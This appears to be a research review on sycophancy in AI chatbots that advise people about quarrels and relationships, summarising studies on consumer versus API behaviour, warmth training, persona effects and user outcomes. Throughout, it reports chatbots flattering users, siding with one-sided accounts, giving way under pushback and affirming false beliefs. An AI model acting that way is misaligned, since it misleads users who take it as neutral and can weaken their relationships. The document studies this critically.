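Alexis Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, an audit done for a training course, found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out the worst thing the other person did, a model may be right to clear that person. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. The effect remained substantial, but the 48% figure is probably too high.

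### Newer models and consumer apps

Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets software send messages to a model. Most people use an app or website, where the company may add instructions, a memory of past chats and other features. In the spring of 2026, Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the reversed-story test on four newer models through both the API and the consumer version. They used 1,000 of the story pairs and submitted each one three times in the consumer version. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties.

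| Model | Through the API | In the consumer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

For three of the four chatbots, the app, which is the version most people use, took the user's side much more often than the API version did. DeepSeek's app did so much less often. The verdicts were fairly stable, with the same result in all three attempts for 91% of pairs. Klem and Peters suggest that instructions to be warm and supportive may explain the increase in the three apps, but their study cannot identify which feature was responsible. Because almost all published tests use the API, their results may understate how often those three chatbots side with ordinary users.

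The newer models were not clearly better than the older ones. Through the API, ChatGPT-5.3 scored about the same as GPT-5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored somewhat worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash somewhat worse than DeepSeek-V3. Small differences mean little because the older and newer models were tested on different samples of the same stories, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash may not be the closest successor to V3. OpenAI's large improvement came earlier, between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

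Klem and Peters also had the models reply at length to 1,000 posts in which Reddit users had blamed the poster. The consumer version of ChatGPT accepted the poster's framing of the situation in 93% of its replies, compared with 63% for ChatGPT through the API. These rates are less reliable than the one-word verdicts because GPT-4o judged the replies. In a sample that two people also checked, GPT-4o judged that 53% of replies accepted the poster's framing, while the two people put the figure at 31% and 36%. The gap between the two versions is more reliable than either rate, since the same judge scored both.

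All four companies have released newer models since these tests, so the results describe the chatbots of spring 2026 and cannot safely be applied to the ones people use now. The earlier record gives little reason to assume that a newer model will be more even-handed.

### Is Reddit a fair judge?

Reddit's verdicts have weaknesses as a standard. The researchers used the top comment on each post as a stand-in for the community's judgement, and the forum's users are mostly strangers writing in English, with largely American norms. *ELEPHANT* cites earlier work finding that the forum clears a disproportionate number of posters, but notes that other people consider it too harsh.

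Reddit users, like chatbots, see only one side of a quarrel. People usually describe a quarrel in a way that favours themselves, so when readers still blame the writer, as they did for the posts in the *Science* study, they probably have good reason. A verdict that clears the writer is weaker evidence, because the other person might have told a different story. The reversed-story test starts from posts whose writers were cleared, but it checks only whether the model's answers are consistent, so it doesn't depend on Reddit's verdicts being correct.

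The human answers to the advice questions are a less natural comparison. Most were popular public replies, and a blunt reply that wins votes on a forum may be very different from what the same person would say to a friend. Shaoshuai Meng, of Peking University, raised this problem in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026. According to excerpts in the Simanaitis Says blog post *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argued that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect real social interactions, in which people are also likely to be sycophantic.

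In their reply to Meng, Cheng and colleagues accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They compared the chatbots with people who had no stake in the conflict because many users expect AI to be neutral in that way. They added that the result also held with judgements from paid online participants, which makes it less likely that Reddit's culture alone explains the finding. They left open whether close friends would side with the user more or less than the strangers did.

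Both positions are reasonable because they address different questions. Comparing chatbots with strangers shows whether they are as impartial as an uninvolved outsider, and on average the chatbots in the *Science* study were not. The comparison cannot show whether the woman would get a fairer hearing from her sister, who knows the boyfriend but loves her. A chatbot's partiality could still do harm even if a friend would be just as partial, particularly if the user thinks the chatbot is neutral.

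### Sycophancy in real conversations

Anthropic also had a language model check the roughly 38,000 guidance conversations in its usage study for sycophancy. The model found it in 9% of all the conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People asked about relationships much more often, so that topic had the most sycophantic conversations overall, perhaps 1,100 in the sample. Often Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. In other cases it helped users find signs of romantic interest in ordinary friendliness when asked.

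Anthropic suggests that Claude's high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations, 25%, is partly due to pushback, where users object to what Claude has said. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. If pushback were the only cause, applying these rates to relationship conversations would give an average of about 11%, well below the actual 25%. Something else must matter more, possibly the users' one-sided accounts.

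The comparison is also biased, because one of the grader's criteria was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude could fail it only if the user challenged it. This may explain some of the difference between 18% and 9%. The figures also don't quite fit together, since the two rates imply an overall figure slightly above 10%, and Anthropic does not explain the discrepancy.

Anthropic's 25% and the 51% in the *Science* study aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Claude is half as partial as the average chatbot. Anthropic sampled whatever users asked, including many cases in which the user had done nothing wrong, whereas every Reddit post in the *Science* study came from someone the forum had blamed. Anthropic also graded whole conversations, in which a model has several chances to give way, while Cheng and colleagues graded single replies.

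The two teams also counted different behaviour. Justified agreement, such as telling a woman who had a plate thrown at her that she is right to leave, would raise Claude's action endorsement rate but would not count as sycophancy. Anthropic's criteria included excessive praise and a failure to speak frankly, which Claude could show without approving of anything the user did. Anthropic's grader was a Claude model, which may have made it lenient.

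Finally, Anthropic calculated its rate as a share of all guidance conversations, while Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that took an explicit stance. That alone can change the result greatly. On the advice questions in the *Science* study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet explicitly affirmed the user in 552 replies, which is 79% of its replies with an explicit stance but only 18% of all its replies.

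## Can a chatbot comfort someone without agreeing with them?

A chatbot can comfort someone without taking their side, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 often does so in its first reply. But when researchers trained five older models to sound warmer, the models also became more likely to accept users' mistaken beliefs. Comfort and agreement seem to be separate behaviours that a model easily learns together.

### Soothe, Reframe and Endorse

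The best evidence that comfort and agreement are separate comes from Chi and colleagues, who took 2,991 posts from four Reddit forums, about half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. They left out posts containing words such as "venting" or "advice", so that only the content would show what the writer wanted. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no instruction about its role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges scored 8,930 of these replies for nine behaviours.

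The researchers then ran an exploratory factor analysis, a statistical method for finding measures that tend to rise and fall together. The nine behaviours fell into three groups, which the researchers named Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The table shows how many replies contained each behaviour, counting all three versions.

| Group | Behaviours | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Acknowledging the user's feelings; calming the user; affirming the user's worth | 80–93% |
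| Reframe | Offering another interpretation; explaining a general psychological pattern; contradicting the user's view of who is to blame | 68–85% |
| Endorse | Agreeing with the user about who is to blame; stating guesses about motives or outcomes as fact; raising the emotional intensity | 19–40% |

Soothe and Endorse had a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so knowing how comforting a reply is barely helps you guess whether it takes the user's side. A very soothing reply would be about as likely as a less soothing one to tell the woman whose boyfriend came home two hours late that he doesn't care.

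The judges' instructions may have produced some of this separation. They required emotional validation to be neutral on the facts, so judges may have given replies that took sides less credit for it. Although the group average doesn't show it, replies that acknowledged feelings were slightly more likely to endorse, and replies that calmed the user were slightly less likely to.

The percentages suggest that chatbots do more than agree. Most replies offered another way to see the situation, and even the most common form of endorsement appeared in only 40% of replies. Some of that endorsement was probably deserved, since people on these forums are sometimes wronged.

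However, the high figures for the other two groups slightly overstate how well GPT-5.6 did. Any reference to the user's emotional state counted as emotional validation, and the scoring guide's example of the weakest kind is "You're probably overreacting a bit". Contradicting the user about blame includes contradicting self-blame. If the woman wrote that she had ruined the evening by shouting, a reply telling her she had done nothing wrong would count, even though it takes her side. The Reframe figures therefore don't show how often GPT-5.6 defended the absent person.

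### Answering as a friend or as a therapist

Both personas made GPT-5.6 more soothing than it was by default, but they moved the other two groups in opposite directions. The table gives the changes in units of standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| | As a friend | As a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
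| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

The therapist persona is the clearest sign that comfort doesn't require agreement, because it raised soothing the most and lowered endorsement. When GPT-5.6 acted as a friend, the share of its replies that stated guesses about motives or outcomes as fact was 13 percentage points higher than when it acted as a therapist, and the share that agreed with the user about blame was 7 points higher. The friend persona did not reliably raise the emotional intensity more often, so its endorsements were usually calm in tone, which may make them harder to spot. Reply length doesn't explain the gap in endorsement, which widened when Chi and colleagues adjusted for length.

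Venting posts drew more soothing than advice posts (by 0.58 standard deviations) and more endorsement (by 0.31). The difference in endorsement shrank to 0.23 after the researchers adjusted for post length, negative emotion, conflict and topic. Different people wrote most of the venting and advice posts, so other differences between the writers may explain part of what remains. The gap between the friend and therapist personas was also wider for venting posts, so someone who asks a chatbot to be a friend and then vents to it is likely to get the most endorsement.

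### What readers notice

Chi and colleagues showed 94 American adults one post each, with its three replies in random order. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, they rated the default replies 2.73, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. These differences are too small to matter, even though the replies differed in how much they endorsed the poster.

These readers caught 60% of confirmed endorsements, compared with 86% for soothing and 67% for reframing. The 60% is based on only 30 cases, of which they caught 18, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The readers probably didn't miss endorsements through carelessness, because they correctly guessed which persona had written a reply 48% of the time, well above the 33% expected by chance. They also had descriptions of the behaviours to look for, which an upset user reading a reply about her own boyfriend would not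 have.

Endorsement is hard for experts to identify too. The two trained raters' agreement was 0.80 for Soothe and 0.69 for Reframe but only 0.40 for Endorse, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The readers may therefore have missed some cases because the category is vague. But both experts had agreed on the 30 confirmed cases, which were presumably the clearer ones, and the readers still missed 12 of them.

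People may perceive agreement as empathy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read conversations in which a chatbot had been instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Readers who found the chatbot more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathetic. Their ratings of sycophancy had three parts. Obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery, went with unfavourable impressions of the chatbot, excitement went with favourable ones, and uncritical agreement had no consistent pattern. People seem to dislike grovelling but often not to mind agreement alone. However, the instructions changed flattery and agreement together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the chatbot seem empathetic.

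In the *Science* experiments, a warmer tone did not change the effect of agreement, so agreement's influence may not come from a pleasant tone.

### What happens when developers train for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether changing a model's style would also change what it says. They took 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies using supervised fine-tuning: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

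The original and warm versions answered the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four sets, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was smallest for general knowledge (4.9 points) and largest for medicine (8.6). In its summary of the study, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might answer that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

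The damage was worse in conditions that resemble emotional support, where people are often sad and may be wrong about what happened. When the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to a question, the gap between the warm and original versions grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness did not reliably change the gap. In other tests, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. The gap was 11 points in those tests, and it rose to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion.

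Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Compared with the originals, the cold models had error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. This suggests that the warm style caused the warm models' extra errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

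The main tests all used questions with correct answers, which most questions about a quarrel don't have. A model might give in to users on one kind of question but not the other. The researchers report only early evidence that warm models also affirm users more in personal-advice cases where the models shouldn't.

### Was it really the warmth?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) reply directly to the *Nature* study in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, arguing that much of the harm comes from the fine-tuning itself. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three small models on them, once with warm rewrites and once with the original replies. Training on the original replies did as much harm as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Llama's accuracy on the test of common falsehoods, for example, fell from 74% to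 65% in both cases. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the training material, which is long chats, and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

This weakens the case against warmth, but mainly for small models. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on their three largest models. Their smallest, Llama-8b, was the only one whose score on a standard test of broad knowledge fell after warmth training. Almost any training of this kind may therefore make small models worse, while larger ones may get worse mainly when trained to be warm. Training the larger models on the original replies would test that explanation.

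The reply also provides little evidence on whether warmth causes sycophancy, because the three small models it tested had almost no room to get worse. Before any training, they avoided the sycophantic answer on only about 4 to 6% of the test questions.

### Separable, but easily learned together

The results from GPT-5.6 and the *Nature* study can both be true because they come from different comparisons. Chi and colleagues compared replies from one finished model and found that the more comforting replies were not the ones that agreed more with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues compared models before and after training that pushed every reply towards warmth. Comfort and agreement can vary independently across a finished model's replies even if training for one would also increase the other.

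The two teams also meant different things by warmth. The training in the *Nature* study encouraged informal wording and validating language as well as empathy. To measure warmth, the researchers had a small language model estimate how likely a reply was after phrases such as "My friend said" and after phrases such as "The stranger said". The more the first estimate exceeded the second, the warmer they rated the reply. This kind of warmth is closer to the friend persona, which raised endorsement in GPT-5.6, than to the therapist persona, which lowered it. So the *Nature* study may show the drawbacks of training a model to talk like a friend rather than of comfort in general.

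Ibrahim and colleagues suggest why models might learn comfort and agreement together. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so the human writing that models learn from contains many examples of kindness combined with evasion. People who rate replies for preference training may add to the problem by rewarding warmth over correctness.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found a link of this kind inside a model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, its activations. The researchers averaged the activations for sycophantic answers (a) and for non-sycophantic ones (b). The difference between the averages gives a direction for sycophancy:

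u = a − b

The researchers found a direction for warmth in the same way. Moving the model's activations along one of these directions should strengthen or weaken that trait. When they pushed Llama 2 7B away from sycophancy, the share of sycophantic choices on a multiple-choice test fell from 85% to 46%, but the share of warm choices also fell, from 61.5% to 26.5%, because the two directions partly overlapped.

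They then tried to lower sycophancy and raise warmth at the same time. With the standard method, the model made warm choices 30% of the time. A mathematical correction that made the two directions independent raised this to 43%, while sycophancy stayed at 51.5%. The correction therefore removed only part of the link between the two traits. Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, and newer models may represent the traits differently.

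Evidence from newer models is more encouraging. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement. It scored sycophancy separately from failures to acknowledge what the user had shared. When told to put accuracy first, all eight models became less sycophantic but worse at acknowledgement. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the most. Its sycophancy failures fell from 64% to 7% of the relevant conversations, while its acknowledgement failures rose from 5.5% to 42%.

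The researchers also gave four of the models an instruction to be both honest and proportionately warm. This cut sycophancy by about half or more without making acknowledgement worse. They had tuned the instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even so, the result shows that current models can be both honest and warm when asked.

The GPT-5.6 results are limited because they cover only the first reply to each post. In the same conversations from Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the first reply. A chatbot might at first comfort the woman without judging her boyfriend, then agree that he is selfish when she insists on it for the third time.

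### Validation at the wrong moment

Even a reply that only acknowledges feelings can come at the wrong time. *I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term over-validation for validating too early, too often or without enough evidence that the person needs it. If a chatbot answers every message by saying the person's frustration makes sense, it soon sounds hollow, even if it never takes a side.

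To study timing, the researchers built M-EDESConv, a collection of about 120,000 replies from supportive conversations in English and Japanese. They labelled about 5,800 replies by hand as validating or not, and trained a classifier to label the rest. A second collection, M-TESC, contains about 3,000 hand-labelled replies from spoken storytelling. The task is to read the conversation so far and decide whether the next reply should validate the speaker. A decision counts as correct if it matches what the person in the original conversation did.

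People offered validation in about 36% of the replies in M-EDESConv. The table compares two small language models with MEGUMI, a detector the researchers designed for the task. The first column can be calculated from the other two and the 36% rate.

| | How often it chose to validate | Choices that matched a person's validation | People's validations it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 38% | 94% |
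| GPT-4.1 nano, shown three examples | 79% | 40% | 87% |
| MEGUMI | 47% | 51% | 66% |

The language models found most of the moments at which people had validated, but only because they chose to validate almost all the time. Their choices were right little more often than random ones would have been (36%). MEGUMI was more selective. It combines a representation of what the speaker means with a representation of the speaker's emotion, and learns how much weight to give each:

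combined signal = h × meaning + (1 − h) × emotion

The weight h is between 0 and 1 and changes from one message to the next. Still, about half the times MEGUMI chose to validate, people had done something else.

The human supporters' choices are also an uncertain standard, since a supporter in a recorded chat may have missed a good moment to validate. The researchers asked three native speakers of each language to judge 200 moments, half of them labelled for validation. The judges agreed with the labels 72% of the time. They chose validation in about two thirds of the cases, so people also seem to lean towards it when asked directly. The language models probably validate too often, but the right amount is less clear than the scores suggest.

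Better timing also came with more missed moments. On those 200 moments, 53% of GPT-4.1 nano's choices to validate matched the labels, and it found 88% of the moments marked for validation. When MEGUMI decided the timing and GPT-4.1 nano wrote the words, 64% of the choices to validate matched the labels, but the system found just 52% of the marked moments. For someone in distress, a missed acknowledgement may well be worse than an unnecessary one.

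The wording of the validation matters too. To test it, the researchers made EmoValidBench, a benchmark in which the model is told that validation is due and only has to write it. Human raters rated the original human replies somewhat higher for emotional understanding (5.92) than replies from GPT-4.1 nano (5.59) or Llama (5.35). Both models are small, so the result may not hold for the leading ones.

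Researchers disagree about how far a validating reply should go beyond what the user has said. Chi and colleagues gave their highest score for emotional validation to replies that identify feelings the user hasn't named, such as a deeper sense of betrayal. Pulipaka and colleagues count it as a failure if a reply invents or exaggerates what the user feels. A chatbot needs evidence to identify an unnamed feeling rather than invent one, and a single message provides very little. If the woman has said only that her boyfriend was two hours late, a chatbot that tells her she must feel betrayed has also implied that he betrayed her.

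## What does one-sided support do to users and their relationships?

After one conversation with a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel, people feel surer they were right and are less willing to make amends than people whose chatbot disapproves. Over three weeks, an agreeable chatbot also left people slightly less satisfied with their dealings with others than a neutral one did. Most of these effects are small, and the experiments measured people's feelings and intentions but not what later happened with their partners or friends. Chatbots also give some people help they could not otherwise afford or bring themselves to ask for.

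### One conversation about a quarrel

In the second part of their *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined being the writer of one of four posts adapted from Reddit. Reddit users had blamed the writer in all four, while GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Some participants read a reply that affirmed what the writer had done, and others read one that disapproved. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They also rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and their repair intention, meaning how willing they were to apologise, try to improve things or change their own behaviour.

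In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to affirm users' actions or to disapprove of them. The affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

The table shows how the people who got agreement differed from those who got disapproval.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Repair intention |
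|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in two tones | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with replies from "a person" or "an AI" | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The effect was smallest in the live chat, the most realistic experiment. Dividing each difference by its percentage gives the approximate average self-rating of people who met disapproval, which was 3.3 in the first experiment and 4.2 in the live chat. People who got agreement averaged almost the same in both, at 5.3 and 5.2. So the experiments differ mainly in how people responded to disapproval. It is presumably easier to admit fault for something a stranger did than for one's own part in a real argument. Some people in the live chat may also have been in the right, whereas the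 researchers had picked the imagined cases because Reddit users blamed the writer.

By the same calculation, the live-chat averages for willingness to make amends were about 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after agreement, so even the second group was a little more willing than unwilling. But people's ratings may not match what they later do. The woman who shouted at her boyfriend for coming home late might give herself a 3 at midnight and still apologise at breakfast. The researchers also examined something closer to behaviour, the letters that participants wrote to the other person. After disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after agreement. That is a large gap, although apologising in a letter written for an experiment is much easier than apologising in person.

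In the imagined conflicts, the researchers varied the reply's tone and whether it was attributed to a person or to AI, but neither made a difference to these judgements. A warm, human-sounding reply had the same effect as a neutral, machine-like one. Participants trusted a reply more and rated it higher when they believed a person had written it, but it changed their judgement no more than a reply they attributed to AI. Knowing that advice comes from a machine therefore seems to offer little protection against its influence, even when people think less of the advice for that reason.

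Agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Users can then take a line like "he doesn't deserve you" as an outside opinion, when most people would put it down to loyalty if a friend said it. The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect, although the researchers found this in an exploratory analysis.

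Participants preferred the agreeable replies that had these effects. They rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions.

### Does agreement do harm, or does disapproval do good?

These experiments had no neutral group, so their main result could mean that agreement made people less willing to apologise or that disapproval made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. That is a fair reason, but the 10% drop in the live chat is therefore the difference between a chatbot that agreed with people and one that disagreed.

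Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They had GPT-4o answer without any instruction to take a side, then used a language model to remove any remaining validating language. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict with either this neutral AI or an agreeable one. Those who talked to the agreeable AI did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at considering that person's perspective. This team is not independent of the teams behind the *Nature* study on warmth, which Lujain Ibrahim and Franziska Hafner also co-wrote, and the *Science* paper, which Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee also worked on.

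This makes it more likely that a good part of the effect in *Science* came from disapproval, but it doesn't settle the question, because the two teams measured different things. The woman could become surer that she was right to shout without thinking any worse of her boyfriend. If disapproval did cause much of the effect, a chatbot that merely stops agreeing will do little to encourage repair. It would also have to raise the other person's side, or ask what she hopes he will understand if she leaves without telling him.

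### Three weeks of agreement

The experiment on blame supplemented five preregistered studies, with 3,075 participants in total, in which Ibrahim and colleagues examined how agreeable chatbots change the way people see those close to them. In the first study, 228 people described a situation on which they would like advice and rated the kinds of support they would hope to get, either from someone close or from an AI. They wanted much more understanding and validation from people than from AI, but about the same amount of practical information from both. In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with an agreeable or a neutral AI. The agreeable AI did better on understanding and validation, which people mostly look for from friends and family, but the two did not detectably differ on information.

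In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the two AIs and then thought about discussing the same matter with the friend, relative or partner they would normally turn to. Those who had talked to the agreeable AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (by 0.26). Both differences were small, but they were larger when the confidant was a friend or relative than when it was a partner. If the woman feels she has dealt with the quarrel after talking to the AI, she may never ring her sister about it.

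For the fourth and longest study, the team recruited a sample that matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 people. Participants in three groups each held 12 conversations over three weeks with an AI that was agreeable, neutral or challenging, depending on the group. A fourth group used no AI for the study. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical agreement could do some harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

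People generally remained more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from their AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for those with the agreeable AI than for those with the neutral one. Those with the agreeable AI also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. A randomly chosen person with the neutral AI would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person with the agreeable one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

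People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the agreeable group the gap was only 0.13 points, though these people did not spend less time with others or feel less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the smaller gap accounted statistically for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction, and they suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge everyone else. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the gap separately, so something else could have caused both changes. They had also registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome.

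Several feared effects did not appear after three weeks of agreement from AI. Compared with people who used neutral AI, users were no less ready to accept that they might be wrong (intellectual humility). They did not rate themselves further above the average person, and their emotional well-being was no different. They rated themselves slightly more favourably relative to people in their own lives, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

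In the fifth study, 500 people had three short exchanges with each type of AI, without labels, and chose the one they would like to keep talking to. Just over half (54.6%) chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who preferred the challenging AI more often called its advice the most objective. Many people seem to recognise that the AI they most enjoy talking to may not give the best advice, and to choose it anyway. Three exchanges are a short trial, though, and people might come to find an agreeable chatbot irritating with longer use.

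Regular use of AI may account for some of the shift away from human advisers, whether or not the AI is especially agreeable. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, on topics such as setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. People in the first two groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice at the end of the study than at the start. The researchers had not set out to make the chatbot agreeable, and after it sometimes heightened the emotion of conversations in a pilot, they instructed it not to do so.

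In the third group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person, but this is only a guess. The difference from the first group was statistically reliable for experts but not quite for friends. Participants in all groups also came to find it more acceptable for people to seek friendship from chatbots. Because every group used AI, it is unclear how much of this came from the conversations and how much from answering the same questions about advice and chatbots all week.

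### Time spent and advice followed

Two other large trials show what may happen to people who regularly confide in a chatbot or act on its suggestions. Neither trial varied how much the chatbot agreed with users, so they cannot isolate the effect of one-sided support.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text or one of two voice versions, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with others, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

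News reports tend to focus on the link between heavier use and worse outcomes, but this is weaker evidence because participants decided how long to use ChatGPT. Someone whose month went badly might well have talked to it more as a result. The researchers did assign the topics and voices, and these had small and mixed effects. At equal amounts of use, people who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier but also slightly less dependent than those who could choose any topic, and both differences faded among heavier users. People who used voice were a little less lonely and dependent than those who typed, but this advantage also disappeared with heavy use.

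Across all groups, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with others. Fang and colleagues point out that the season or the holidays could explain both changes, because the study had no group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) makes the same criticism. Even "heavy use" in Fang and colleagues' study was not much for someone working through a break-up. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user about 28.

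The other trial, from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether people follow a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions, 60% said the same, so part of the 76% may reflect a general readiness to say yes. Still, people were not much more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% reported following the advice.

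Their well-being, which the researchers scored by combining standard questionnaires, did not improve. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups had similar scores, and both were roughly back where they had started. People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

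The advice may still have been useful. A person can handle a quarrel better without becoming measurably happier, and twenty minutes even with a therapist might not affect a general well-being score three weeks later. The trial does show that people often act on chatbots' suggestions about personal matters, at least by their own account, which makes a one-sided reply more consequential. If the chatbot tells the woman to leave for her sister's without a word, there is a fair chance that she will. Luettgau and colleagues found no overall link between sycophancy and following advice, although an exploratory analysis found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery. They also screened out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial cannot show what people do with bad advice.

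### What people get out of it

Trials like these mostly assign a chatbot to people who had not gone looking for one that day. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks, and the study lasted six months.

Participants often mentioned money. One had stopped going to therapy because of the cost, and another could not afford $200 or even an online service's reduced rate. Others had lost their insurance, faced months-long waiting lists, or moved for work and left both a therapist and their friends behind. One immigrant used ChatGPT to work out how to handle situations in an unfamiliar culture without having to ask anyone.

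Several participants had friends but preferred not to call them because they worried about becoming the person who always has a problem. One said that people who love you may never find you a burden, but "you still don't want to be a burden". For most participants, the chatbot did not replace anyone. They used it when their therapist was unavailable, or for worries that seemed too small or too embarrassing to take to a friend. They valued its immediate answers and lack of judgement, and it helped them put their feelings into words. A remote worker with few other contacts described Claude as a "pseudo friend". Another participant said she had no person to talk to and wished she did.

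The same people described the downsides of this support. One had noticed after some months that whatever she wrote, the chatbot would "validate me and tell me I was right". Another said it encouraged her to keep dissecting every conversation when she would otherwise have moved on sooner, which is very close to co-rumination. One participant said the chatbot's constant follow-up questions made her spiral, and that a talk with her human therapist then resolved the problem. Most knew about these risks but kept using the chatbot, because the alternative was often no support at all.

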